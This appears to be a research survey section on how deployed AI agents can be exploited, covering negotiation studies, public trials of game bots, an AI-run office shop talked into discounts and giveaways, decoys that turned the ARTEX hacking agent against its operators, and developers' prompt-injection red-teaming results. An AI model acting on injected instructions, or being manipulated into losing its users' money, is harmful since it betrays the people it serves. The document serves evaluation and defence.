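A trained negotiator may have learned to bargain well in general or just learned the quirks of the agent it trained against. Wang and colleagues could tell the difference in Go because their adversary lost to amateurs, completing a non-transitive cycle. In bargaining, the equivalent test is to pair the trained agent with a counterpart it did not train against.

Liu and colleagues ran this test with GPT-5.4 as the seller. Their trained buyer's score fell from 0.77 to 0.41, or 53% of the original. The larger models kept less of their scores, with GPT-5.4 keeping 45%, DeepSeek 38% and Kimi 31%. GPT-5.4 was probably a tougher seller, and most of what the trained buyer had learned seems to be general skill rather than ways to exploit its practice partner.

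In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found a clearer case of exploitation. They trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms against two frozen buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in its training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Scores ran from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's ideal contract.

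Most of the sellers improved. One version of the smallest seller, trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to its weights) ten times the standard, raised its average score by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while the same gap for other sellers of that size was between 0.032 and 0.079. These figures imply that it gained little or nothing against Claude. In its failed negotiations, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a seller pushed hard enough "exploits the pool" of buyers it trains against. They tested only one buyer from each company, so they cannot say whether other GPT models share this one's weakness.

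This seller would have looked like a modest success from its average score alone. Testing it only against GPT buyers would have misled a developer even more.

Practice against a fixed opponent does not always produce a strong negotiator. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. They tested every stage on GPT-4.1 and on o3-mini, which the models had not met. As a buyer, the smaller model's share of the gain changed as follows:

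| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

The benefit of imitation carried over to the unfamiliar opponent, so it was not specific to GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then undid that benefit. The outcome reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the models learned to close deals on almost any terms. With a better reward, the same training might have found weaknesses in GPT-4.1. Bergemann and colleagues recommend training against varied opponents to prevent strategies that work against only one.

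*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also describes a test of its buyer against a DeepSeek seller, an unfamiliar opponent. The buyer had learned from dialogues that people preferred, in which its opponents were GPT and Gemini models.

All these researchers wanted to build good negotiators. None of them trained an adversary purely to beat one bargaining agent, as *Beyond Reasoning* did for Liar's Poker. Such an adversary might gain more than these results suggest.

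### Weaknesses that many models share

A negotiator that beats several models may still be exploiting a weakness they share. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language-model agents accurately work out what the other side values but do not reliably use this to get better deals. The agents' final agreements depend heavily on the opening offers. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' buyer did well with a $10 opening and also did well against a seller it had never faced.

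The larger sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained also changed their openings. The largest seller named specific terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations before training and in 99.7% after training at three times the standard learning rate. The researchers could not tell whether the openings caused the higher scores, and they did not test a simple script that names one price and waits. If such a script did nearly as well, an opponent would have little need for training.

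Microsoft's experiments suggest another weakness that needs no training to exploit. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistants bought meals or building work for up to 100 customers from up to 300 businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, making a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A restaurant could exploit this by answering quickly, without cheating.

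More choice also made the assistants' purchases worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals.

They also tried dishonest advertising, such as invented awards and customer reviews. According to InfoQ (2025), these claims led two small models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, to pay the dishonest business more. Newer models may resist such claims better.

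None of the three studies that trained negotiators by reinforcement learning tested them against people, so it is unclear whether a person would find the negotiators hard to beat or easy to beat, like the adversary that beat KataGo. This affects the remedy, because an owner whose agent has an unusual weakness can switch to another model, but switching will not help if all the available models make the same mistake.

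### Why a bad bargain is hard to notice

The record of a hijacked agent's actions shows something its user never asked for, such as sending a resignation letter, whereas an agent that loses a negotiation has still done what its user asked. The untrained buyer that paid $56 for cologne bought the right item and stayed within its budget, so a check for forbidden actions or overspending would have found nothing wrong.

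Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that the main standards for communication between agents specify how messages travel but do not guarantee that a deal is fair or efficient. They built software that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. Such a check can stop invalid offers, but it does not prevent a poor deal reached through valid ones. They also suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too early, in which case concessions that cost the user money would look like politeness.

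To measure the loss, the user would have to know what price the other side would have accepted. Researchers know this because they set the seller's cost, but a real seller keeps it secret. Small losses can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary price variation. Suppose an agent overpays by 3% on average, and prices for comparable purchases vary with a standard deviation of 15%. The average overpayment would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, after about $(2 \times 15/3)^2 = 100$ purchases. Few people make that many comparable purchases, although a company that runs the agent for thousands of customers could pool their records.

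Common measures of success, such as the number of completed sales, can improve while an agent's share of the gain falls. After imitation training, the larger of Bergemann and colleagues' two models, acting as a seller, closed 49% of possible deals with GPT-4.1. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99%, but its share of the gain fell back to about 40%, close to where it had started.

Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models. In negotiations where no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss to OpenAI's o3 model 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. The owner could detect these losses by comparing each price with the cost, but that comparison would not reveal that a seller had accepted too small a profit.

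A negotiator can gain more than its counterpart loses, which makes harm even harder to measure. At the standard learning rate, the buyers' losses equalled about 90% of what Tabacof and Joglekar's two largest sellers gained. At three times that rate, they equalled only about half, because the sellers had found terms that left the two sides better off in total. A buyer's owner who saw only that the seller was doing better could not tell how much of the improvement came at the buyer's expense.

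### Memory of past dealings

People protect themselves from sharp traders partly by remembering them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can do the same. Five agents negotiated over 20 projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the others read the record and updated a trust score for each participant. They carried only these scores into the next game.

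By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and scoring method. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. The agents also needed instructions on how to use them. With both, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate rose from 45.5% to as much as 68.5% in one setting, while Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited much less.

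This is encouraging evidence about saboteurs, but the saboteur had to block deals, and its votes appeared in the public record. An opponent trained to out-bargain the agent would try to make deals succeed, so it would probably look cooperative in the same record. The method could also penalise honest agents that bargain hard. When Gemini scored the others on a fixed list of behaviours, such agents made most of the proposals it voted on with low trust.

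The participants in this experiment also kept the same identities throughout. A dishonest seller could open a new account, and a shopping agent that starts each purchase with no memory would not recognise a returning seller even under the same account.

Memory can also help the opponent. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiate tariffs and trade for six simulated countries. One agent kept records of past deals and a profile of each counterpart, and played 20 games in a row against the same fixed agent without changing its model's weights. Its economic score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version that kept no memory between games reached only 65.2.

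Some of this improvement may have come from learning how the simulated economy works rather than how the opponent behaves, since the researchers did not test the experienced agent against a new opponent. Still, the experiment suggests that an opponent may benefit from repeated dealings with a fixed agent without training a model. A retailer that meets the same shopping agent thousands of times a day could collect such records much faster than any single customer could collect records of the retailer.

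## Cases from public matches, markets and live services

A retailer with good records may be able to find a shopping agent's habits without training an adversarial policy. In the best-known cases outside the laboratory, people probed a deployed agent by hand to win a prize, make money or protect their own computers. Most of them saw only what the agent did in ordinary use, and they had far fewer attempts than a trained adversary gets, so a trained policy might have found more.

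### A bot that a champion called unbeatable

In August 2017, OpenAI demonstrated a bot that played one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a video game in which players control heroes and try to destroy each other's buildings. The bot had learned mainly by playing against itself. During the week of The International, the game's annual championship, it beat the top player Arteezy 10–0, the leading one-on-one player Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

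OpenAI then let people at the event play against the bot, and they played more than 1,000 games. Valve, which publishes Dota 2, offered 50 in-game prizes for beating it. The technology site htxt.co.za reports that players had claimed all 50 by the end of the night.

OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three groups. In the first, the player drew the game's computer-controlled soldiers away until the bot's tower fell. In the second, the player chose unusual equipment that gave an early speed advantage. The third took a lot of skill in ordinary fighting, so it may not count as an exploit. Several people who managed the third had lower ratings than the professionals who had lost to the bot. However, the professionals had played only a handful of games each, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 1,000 games people won.

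OpenAI had already fixed one weakness that week. On Monday, a professional called Pajkatt won a game with an item the bot had never trained against. The team added the item to the bot's training, and by Thursday the bot was much stronger. OpenAI expected it could fix the later exploits in a similar way, but said the full five-on-five game would need a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

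### OpenAI Five against the internet

That system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champion team 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) said that it had known the one-on-one bot would be exploitable, and that it did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, it let anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April. The table takes one count from Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) and the rest from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

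| Competitive games in the public trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 3,193 |
| Games played | 7,257 |
| Games OpenAI Five won | 7,215 |
| Of these, games the human team abandoned | 3,140 |
| Games human teams won | 42 |
| Human teams with at least one win | 29 |
| Wins by the most successful team | 10 |

OpenAI reported a win rate of 99.4%, counting abandoned games as wins. That is mostly fair because people tended to give up when they were losing. Without those games, the rate was 99.0%.

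One team accounted for 10 of the 42 losses, and Engadget reports that only three others won three games in a row. Ten wins against an opponent that beats nearly everyone suggest this team had found a way to win that it could repeat, though this depends on how many games it played.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans first beat the bot after 459 games and about six hours. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue the system's weaknesses, but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on bots with hand-written rules.

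This result is much better than the 2017 one, and it is stronger evidence than most public trials because OpenAI counted every game. But the teams had little time to learn, averaging only 2.3 games each. Their combined games were less than 1% of the roughly one million that the cyclic adversary played while training against KataGo. OpenAI Five also supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which left people fewer unusual strategies to try. OpenAI had already decided to retire it from competition, so teams could not build on what they had learned, and there was no repaired version to test.

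### Why AlphaStar played anonymously

OpenAI told people what they were playing against, but DeepMind concealed the identity of AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. In 2019, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on the game's official online ladder, which matches players of similar rating. Its opponents had agreed that they might play against it, but did not know when they were doing so.

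DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did against people using their usual mix of strategies, according to *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the announcement of the trial by StarCraft II's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment. AlphaStar did not learn from these games. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

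Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its games were a good test of ordinary strength but a poor test of exploitability. Opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar had no reason to try a strategy designed for it, and they could not ask for a rematch. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the games "do not directly measure" how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to an opponent who played it repeatedly.

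During a test of an earlier version, players recognised AlphaStar after only 50 games, despite its disguise. They noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and in the replays they saw actions that a person would find very hard or impossible. DeepMind halted the test while the program's rating was still rising, then used several accounts for the final version and switched between them. The owner of a widely deployed agent would find it much harder to keep the agent's identity secret, because the agent would have thousands of encounters a day.

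One professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, did get to play AlphaStar repeatedly and knowingly. He lost five games in a row to it in December 2018, then won a live game the following month by exploiting what AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls a blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. The live version had a more restricted view of the map than the one that had beaten him, so his win may have had as much to do with that restriction as with experience. DeepMind trained the final version in a league that included opponents designed solely to find its weaknesses, but Komincz still said, in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), that as a professional he could spot some of them.

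### Poker professionals and overnight repairs

In January 2017, four leading professionals played a total of 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They knew Libratus was their opponent and compared notes in the evenings. They shared $200,000 in prize money according to how well they did, so each had a reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

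Libratus changed during the match. Its basic strategy covered only some of the possible bet sizes, and it treated any other bet as a similar one it knew. The professionals looked for bets that it handled badly. Each night, the program used the bets they had made to identify the most important gaps in its strategy, and calculated proper replies on a supercomputer. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) describes these repairs as one of the program's three main components. A professional who found a weakness might therefore have been able to exploit it for only a day or so.

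The professionals finished $1,766,250 in chips behind the AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. They lost an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, a very large margin between strong players.

The match does not show how much of that margin came from the repairs, because the professionals never played a version without them. The repairs also depended on opponents revealing a weakness by using it, so someone who saved a discovery for a few large pots would have given Libratus less evidence of the weakness. An agent that learns from its opponents risks being steered into new mistakes, but the four professionals probably had little chance of doing this because Libratus calculated sounder replies instead of adjusting its play to beat them.

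*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) also describes tests in which experts looked for weaknesses, in this case in programs for a seven-player board game. The winner and runner-up of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention were invited to play against six copies of the same program. An equal share of the score would be one seventh, or 14.3%, so a person who averaged less than that had failed to exploit the program.

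The two experts played 35 games against each of three programs. They played the newest one last, after practicing against the other two, which should have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers concluded that it seemed less exploitable than earlier programs, but acknowledged that the sample was small. They also trained an adversary against their program, so this is a rare case of the same agent facing both human experts and a trained adversary.

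### Traders who predicted a program's prices

In the late 2000s, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, worked out how a program that quoted share prices in Oslo responded to trades. The program belonged to Timber Hill, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers. In rarely traded shares, it adjusted its prices so predictably that the two men could move a price with their own orders and profit from the change. They needed only an ordinary trading account and the prices visible to every trader. It is not clear how long they took to learn the pattern.

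Together they made about 400,000 kroner, roughly $70,000 at the time. An Oslo court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

This is one of the closest real cases to a counter-policy, even though the traders worked by hand. They placed real orders and did not tamper with the program. Their method depended on how that particular program behaved, so a market maker that reacted differently would not have lost money in the same way.

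A much larger case took place on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency. Some traders there run bots that look for pending transactions and place their own trades around them to profit from the resulting price changes. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that in April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of such bots by running a validator, one of the computers that check transactions and add them to the ledger.

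Prosecutors alleged that the brothers planned the operation for months and studied how the bots traded. Anyone can study the bots to some extent, because the ledger records every completed trade. The brothers then lured the bots into trap transactions. But they also relied on a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use. Its developers released a fix soon afterwards. The bots' predictable behavior was therefore only part of the reason for the loss, and the $25 million is a poor guide to what prediction alone would have earned.

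The jury in the criminal case failed to agree on a verdict in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and related charges on 16 November 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no evidence that they had made any material misrepresentation and noted that they had not traded on a regulated market whose rules prohibited their conduct. She said she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws under which they had not been charged.

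Both prosecutions took years and failed. They involved different laws and very different conduct, so they do not establish a general right to exploit trading programs. But an operator who leaves a predictable agent in a market cannot count on the courts to punish people who exploit it.

### Customers who talked a shopkeeper into discounts

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who could see the agent's replies and prices and try again whenever they liked.

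Customers soon found that they could get discounts from the agent by asking. It handed out many discount codes and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. After one employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff, the agent announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, though not all of this loss was due to the customers' persuasion. The largest drop came after the agent bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

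Anthropic responded with newer models, better tools for tracking costs, procedures the agent had to follow before quoting a price, and a second agent as manager. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. However, the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop money. Counting only discounts would therefore have made the agent look much harder to exploit than it was.

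In late 2025, Anthropic put a version of the shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where journalists tested what they could get from it. Within weeks they had persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the business was about $1,000 in debt.

These sums are small, and the customers were mostly playing. They risked nothing, and Anthropic had invited them to find problems, so they may have tried harder than ordinary shoppers would. But a real shop could attract people who would keep a successful trick to themselves. The models date from 2025, and current ones may be harder to persuade. Still, GPT-Red's success against OpenAI's office vending machine in 2026 shows that newer AI shopkeepers can lose money to an opponent that has practised in a simulation.

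### Defenders who deceived a hacking agent

The target in the most recent case was ARTEX, an open-source agent that uses language models to look for weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. A developer published it in July 2026 as a security testing tool, and criminals began to misuse it that summer. The developer deleted the original in late October, but many modified copies remained in use, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

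Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes its use in real intrusions.

Because the program was public, defenders could run their own copies and study them for as long as they liked. Three groups published results within about two weeks of one another, some four months after the program's release:

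- The security firm Tracebit ran ARTEX 59 times in a cloud environment that contained decoys, which raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The program touched at least one in every run, usually within five minutes, according to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*.
- Researchers at the Danish firm Baldur got ARTEX to attack the computer it was running on, then gained control of that computer. The agent at first seemed to suspect a trap but went ahead after they changed their approach, as Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, describes.
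- The security firm NebuSec built seven decoys for one version of ARTEX. Six of them gave the firm control of the environment in which the agent was running in 33 of 36 tests, and the seventh did so in all eight of its tests.

David (2026) warns in *ARTEX Honeypots* that NebuSec's figures are not a real-world success rate. The researchers tested the program's standard version in their own laboratory, but a criminal might use a modified copy or a different language model. Tracebit's perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, even if real networks resemble the one it built. Tracebit also sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

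NebuSec's decoys exploited flaws in the software around the model rather than using prompt injection. A better model would not necessarily fix those flaws. David recommends that anyone who uses such agents run each task in an isolated, disposable environment with no secrets in it, which could limit the damage.

Publishing the decoys could help criminals repair their copies. NebuSec replied that secrecy is not a lasting defence. Guy Amir, head of Vision Security, sees the results as evidence that hacking agents grab any password or source code they find, without the wariness of a human intruder. He also cautions that taking over an attacker's computer may be illegal in some countries. None of the three groups reported using its method against a criminal, so it is unclear how much these weaknesses have harmed the people who run ARTEX.

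### Unreported wins and uncounted attempts

It would be a mistake to estimate from these cases how often people manage to exploit deployed agents. Suppose that opponents make $N$ attempts, each succeeds with probability $p$, and a fraction $r$ of the successes becomes public. The expected number of public cases is then

$$N \times p \times r$$

Five publicly reported cases could come from an agent that is very easy to exploit or from one that is hard to exploit. An easily exploited agent would produce five if half of 100 attempts succeeded and one success in ten became known. An agent that is hard to exploit would also produce five if one in 2,000 of a million attempts succeeded and one success in a hundred became known.

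The share of cases that become public probably varies a great deal between fields. Someone who beats a famous game program gains prestige by announcing it, and a security firm gains customers by announcing an attack it has found. A trader who discovers how a rival's program sets prices loses the advantage as soon as others find out. The two trading cases became widely known because prosecutors brought charges. Traders who made smaller profits or attracted no attention would not appear in any list of cases.

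A company may not notice that an opponent is exploiting its agent, and if it does, it may prefer to fix the weakness without disclosing it. The companies that ran public trials also decided how long they lasted, which version people faced and what to publish. OpenAI published the number of games for its 2019 trial, but gave only a rough total and no win rate for the 2017 event, where its bot did much worse than in 2019.

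Even a complete count of attempts would not show how hard people tried. A professional's failure to find a weakness in 20 days is stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit than a casual player's failure in one game. Skill at the game may also differ from skill at finding weaknesses, since strong players began to use the cyclic attack on Go servers only after a trained adversary had found it.

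## How to test a frontier agent for exploitability

A developer that attacks its own agent can count every attempt, including the failed ones that public cases usually leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI published such results in autumn 2026, in the system cards (safety reports) for their new models. Their tests of whether an outsider can misdirect an agent mostly cover prompt injection.

### What developers report

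The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026). Anthropic tested the model on coding and on operating a computer through its screen using Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new one. For web browsing, Anthropic reused attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

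The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
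| Web browsing, reused attacks | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what the agent reads for hidden instructions. In the browsing test, another program could also block the agent's actions.

OpenAI mainly used its own automated attackers. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about one eighteenth as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

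Both companies also used a collection of about 1,800 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public contests. The estimated rate of success within 15 attempts per scenario was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against Astra. The comparison is only rough because the companies tested their models with different safeguards.

These attacks were written for other models. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the contests usually do worse on the collection because people tailored many of the attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that the contests did not target. The scores mostly measure how well old attacks transfer to a new model, and an attacker who prepared for that model might succeed much more often.

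The collection also gets harder as Gray Swan adds to it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In the September card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The test had also changed in other ways, but the new attacks probably account for much of the increase.

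A model can improve on the standard tests and still develop a new weakness elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the weakness to text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text as an area where the model behaves differently from its predecessor.

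### Government evaluations and legal duties

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early official study that tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest attack from an existing public collection succeeded 11% of the time. After experts developed new attacks for this agent, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended tests that adapt to new systems and allow repeated attempts.

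*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger public contest, to which CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, contributed. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in the final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

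The law requires some testing, but in general terms. The European Union's AI Act is taking effect in stages. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

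None of these laws sets a budget for the attacker or a maximum success rate. The duties on general-purpose models and frontier developers also focus on large-scale harm, so they probably don't cover a shopping agent that regularly overpays.

### Parts of a fuller test

The table lists what a fuller test could include. "Established" means Anthropic or OpenAI reported doing the item, at least in part, for a model released in autumn 2026. "Proposed" means researchers or officials have recommended it or used it in published experiments, but neither company's prompt-injection results include it. "Inferred" means it follows from evidence about other agents or tasks and does not appear to be a published standard for testing language-model agents.

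| Part of the test | Status | Who has used or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated access and configuration | Established | Anthropic; Dziemian and colleagues |
| Repeated attempts | Established | Anthropic; OpenAI; US AI Safety Institute |
| Several independent attackers | Established in part | OpenAI; Jain and colleagues |
| Attacks developed on older versions | Established | Anthropic; OpenAI |
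| Attacker trained against the exact release | Proposed | Nasr and colleagues; Shah and colleagues |
| Success plotted against the attacker's training budget | Proposed | Timbers and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues |
| Fresh attack after every patch | Proposed | Gleave and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues |
| Human replication of attacks found by machine | Inferred | Used in Go |
| Attacks developed on copies | Inferred | Used on simpler agents |
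| Check for non-transitivity | Inferred | Used in Go and robot contests |
| Contests without injected text | Inferred | Used in bargaining research |

### The target and the attacker's access

Readers need to know which system the attacker faced to interpret a success rate. When one of Anthropic's safety filters flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, so all the successes were against Opus 4.8.

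The combined rate of 9.26% describes what customers would encounter in such tasks, while the zero describes Fable 5.1 only on the requests that reached it. The filter did not choose those requests at random, so the model might have done worse on the others.

A single setting can change the result. When the stronger Shade attacked Claude Sonnet 5 without safeguards, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts with the model's step-by-step thinking on and 40.30% with it off. Gray Swan discovered that some tests in earlier Claude system cards were labelled as having thinking off when it was on. A developer therefore has to state the model version, settings, tools and safeguards, and whether the agent remembers earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues recommend reporting results for agents with and without that memory.

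The attacker's access matters just as much. In the public contest, participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause, but could not see full descriptions of the agent's tools. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real outsider would usually know less. Anthropic similarly notes that Shade practises on the test scenarios themselves, while real attackers do not know the target's exact setup and increase their risk of detection with repeated attempts.

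This is a fair reason not to treat the results as forecasts, but an attacker who can buy the same product may learn a lot about its setup. A useful test would measure the attacker's success at two or more levels of access, for example when the attacker can only observe the finished agent's behaviour and when they can practise against it privately without limit.

### An attacker trained for the release

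The two versions of Shade show how much test results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The next table compares the two in the same 40 coding scenarios, with the models' thinking switched on.

| Model | Original Shade, no safeguards | Stronger Shade, no safeguards | Stronger Shade, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
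| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Without safeguards, Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the original Shade, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against Shade's successor. A customer who chose between the models based on the first test could have chosen badly.

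Anthropic calls the stronger attacker "highly permissive" because it practised on the same scenarios used for the test, but plans to make it the main coding benchmark. Anthropic does not report training either version against Fable 5.1 itself. Retraining Shade on the finished model would be the closest equivalent to the method that beat KataGo. Slingshot's uneven results on unfamiliar models suggest that testing with an attacker trained on a different model can make a weakness look much smaller than it is.

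A developer needs to retrain the attacker after every patch, and preferably also train a new one with no training against earlier versions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that further training raised one adversary's win rate against a patched KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used.

### Attempts, budgets and perfect scores

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

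$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

An attacker can spread those attempts across the many users of a widely deployed agent instead of attacking one user repeatedly. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the email fooled 1% of the agents that read it, it would affect about ten users.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so this formula cannot replace a longer test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some scenarios were easy to attack while in others almost every attempt failed, so repetition helped little.

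Exploitability also depends on the kind of task, so an average across tasks can hide a serious weakness in one of them. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

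Counting the scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once is also useful. Against the original Shade, Opus 5 failed in less than a third as many attempts as Fable 5.1, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, almost as many as the 31 for Fable 5.1. An attacker who needs only one success would care more about the number of scenarios.

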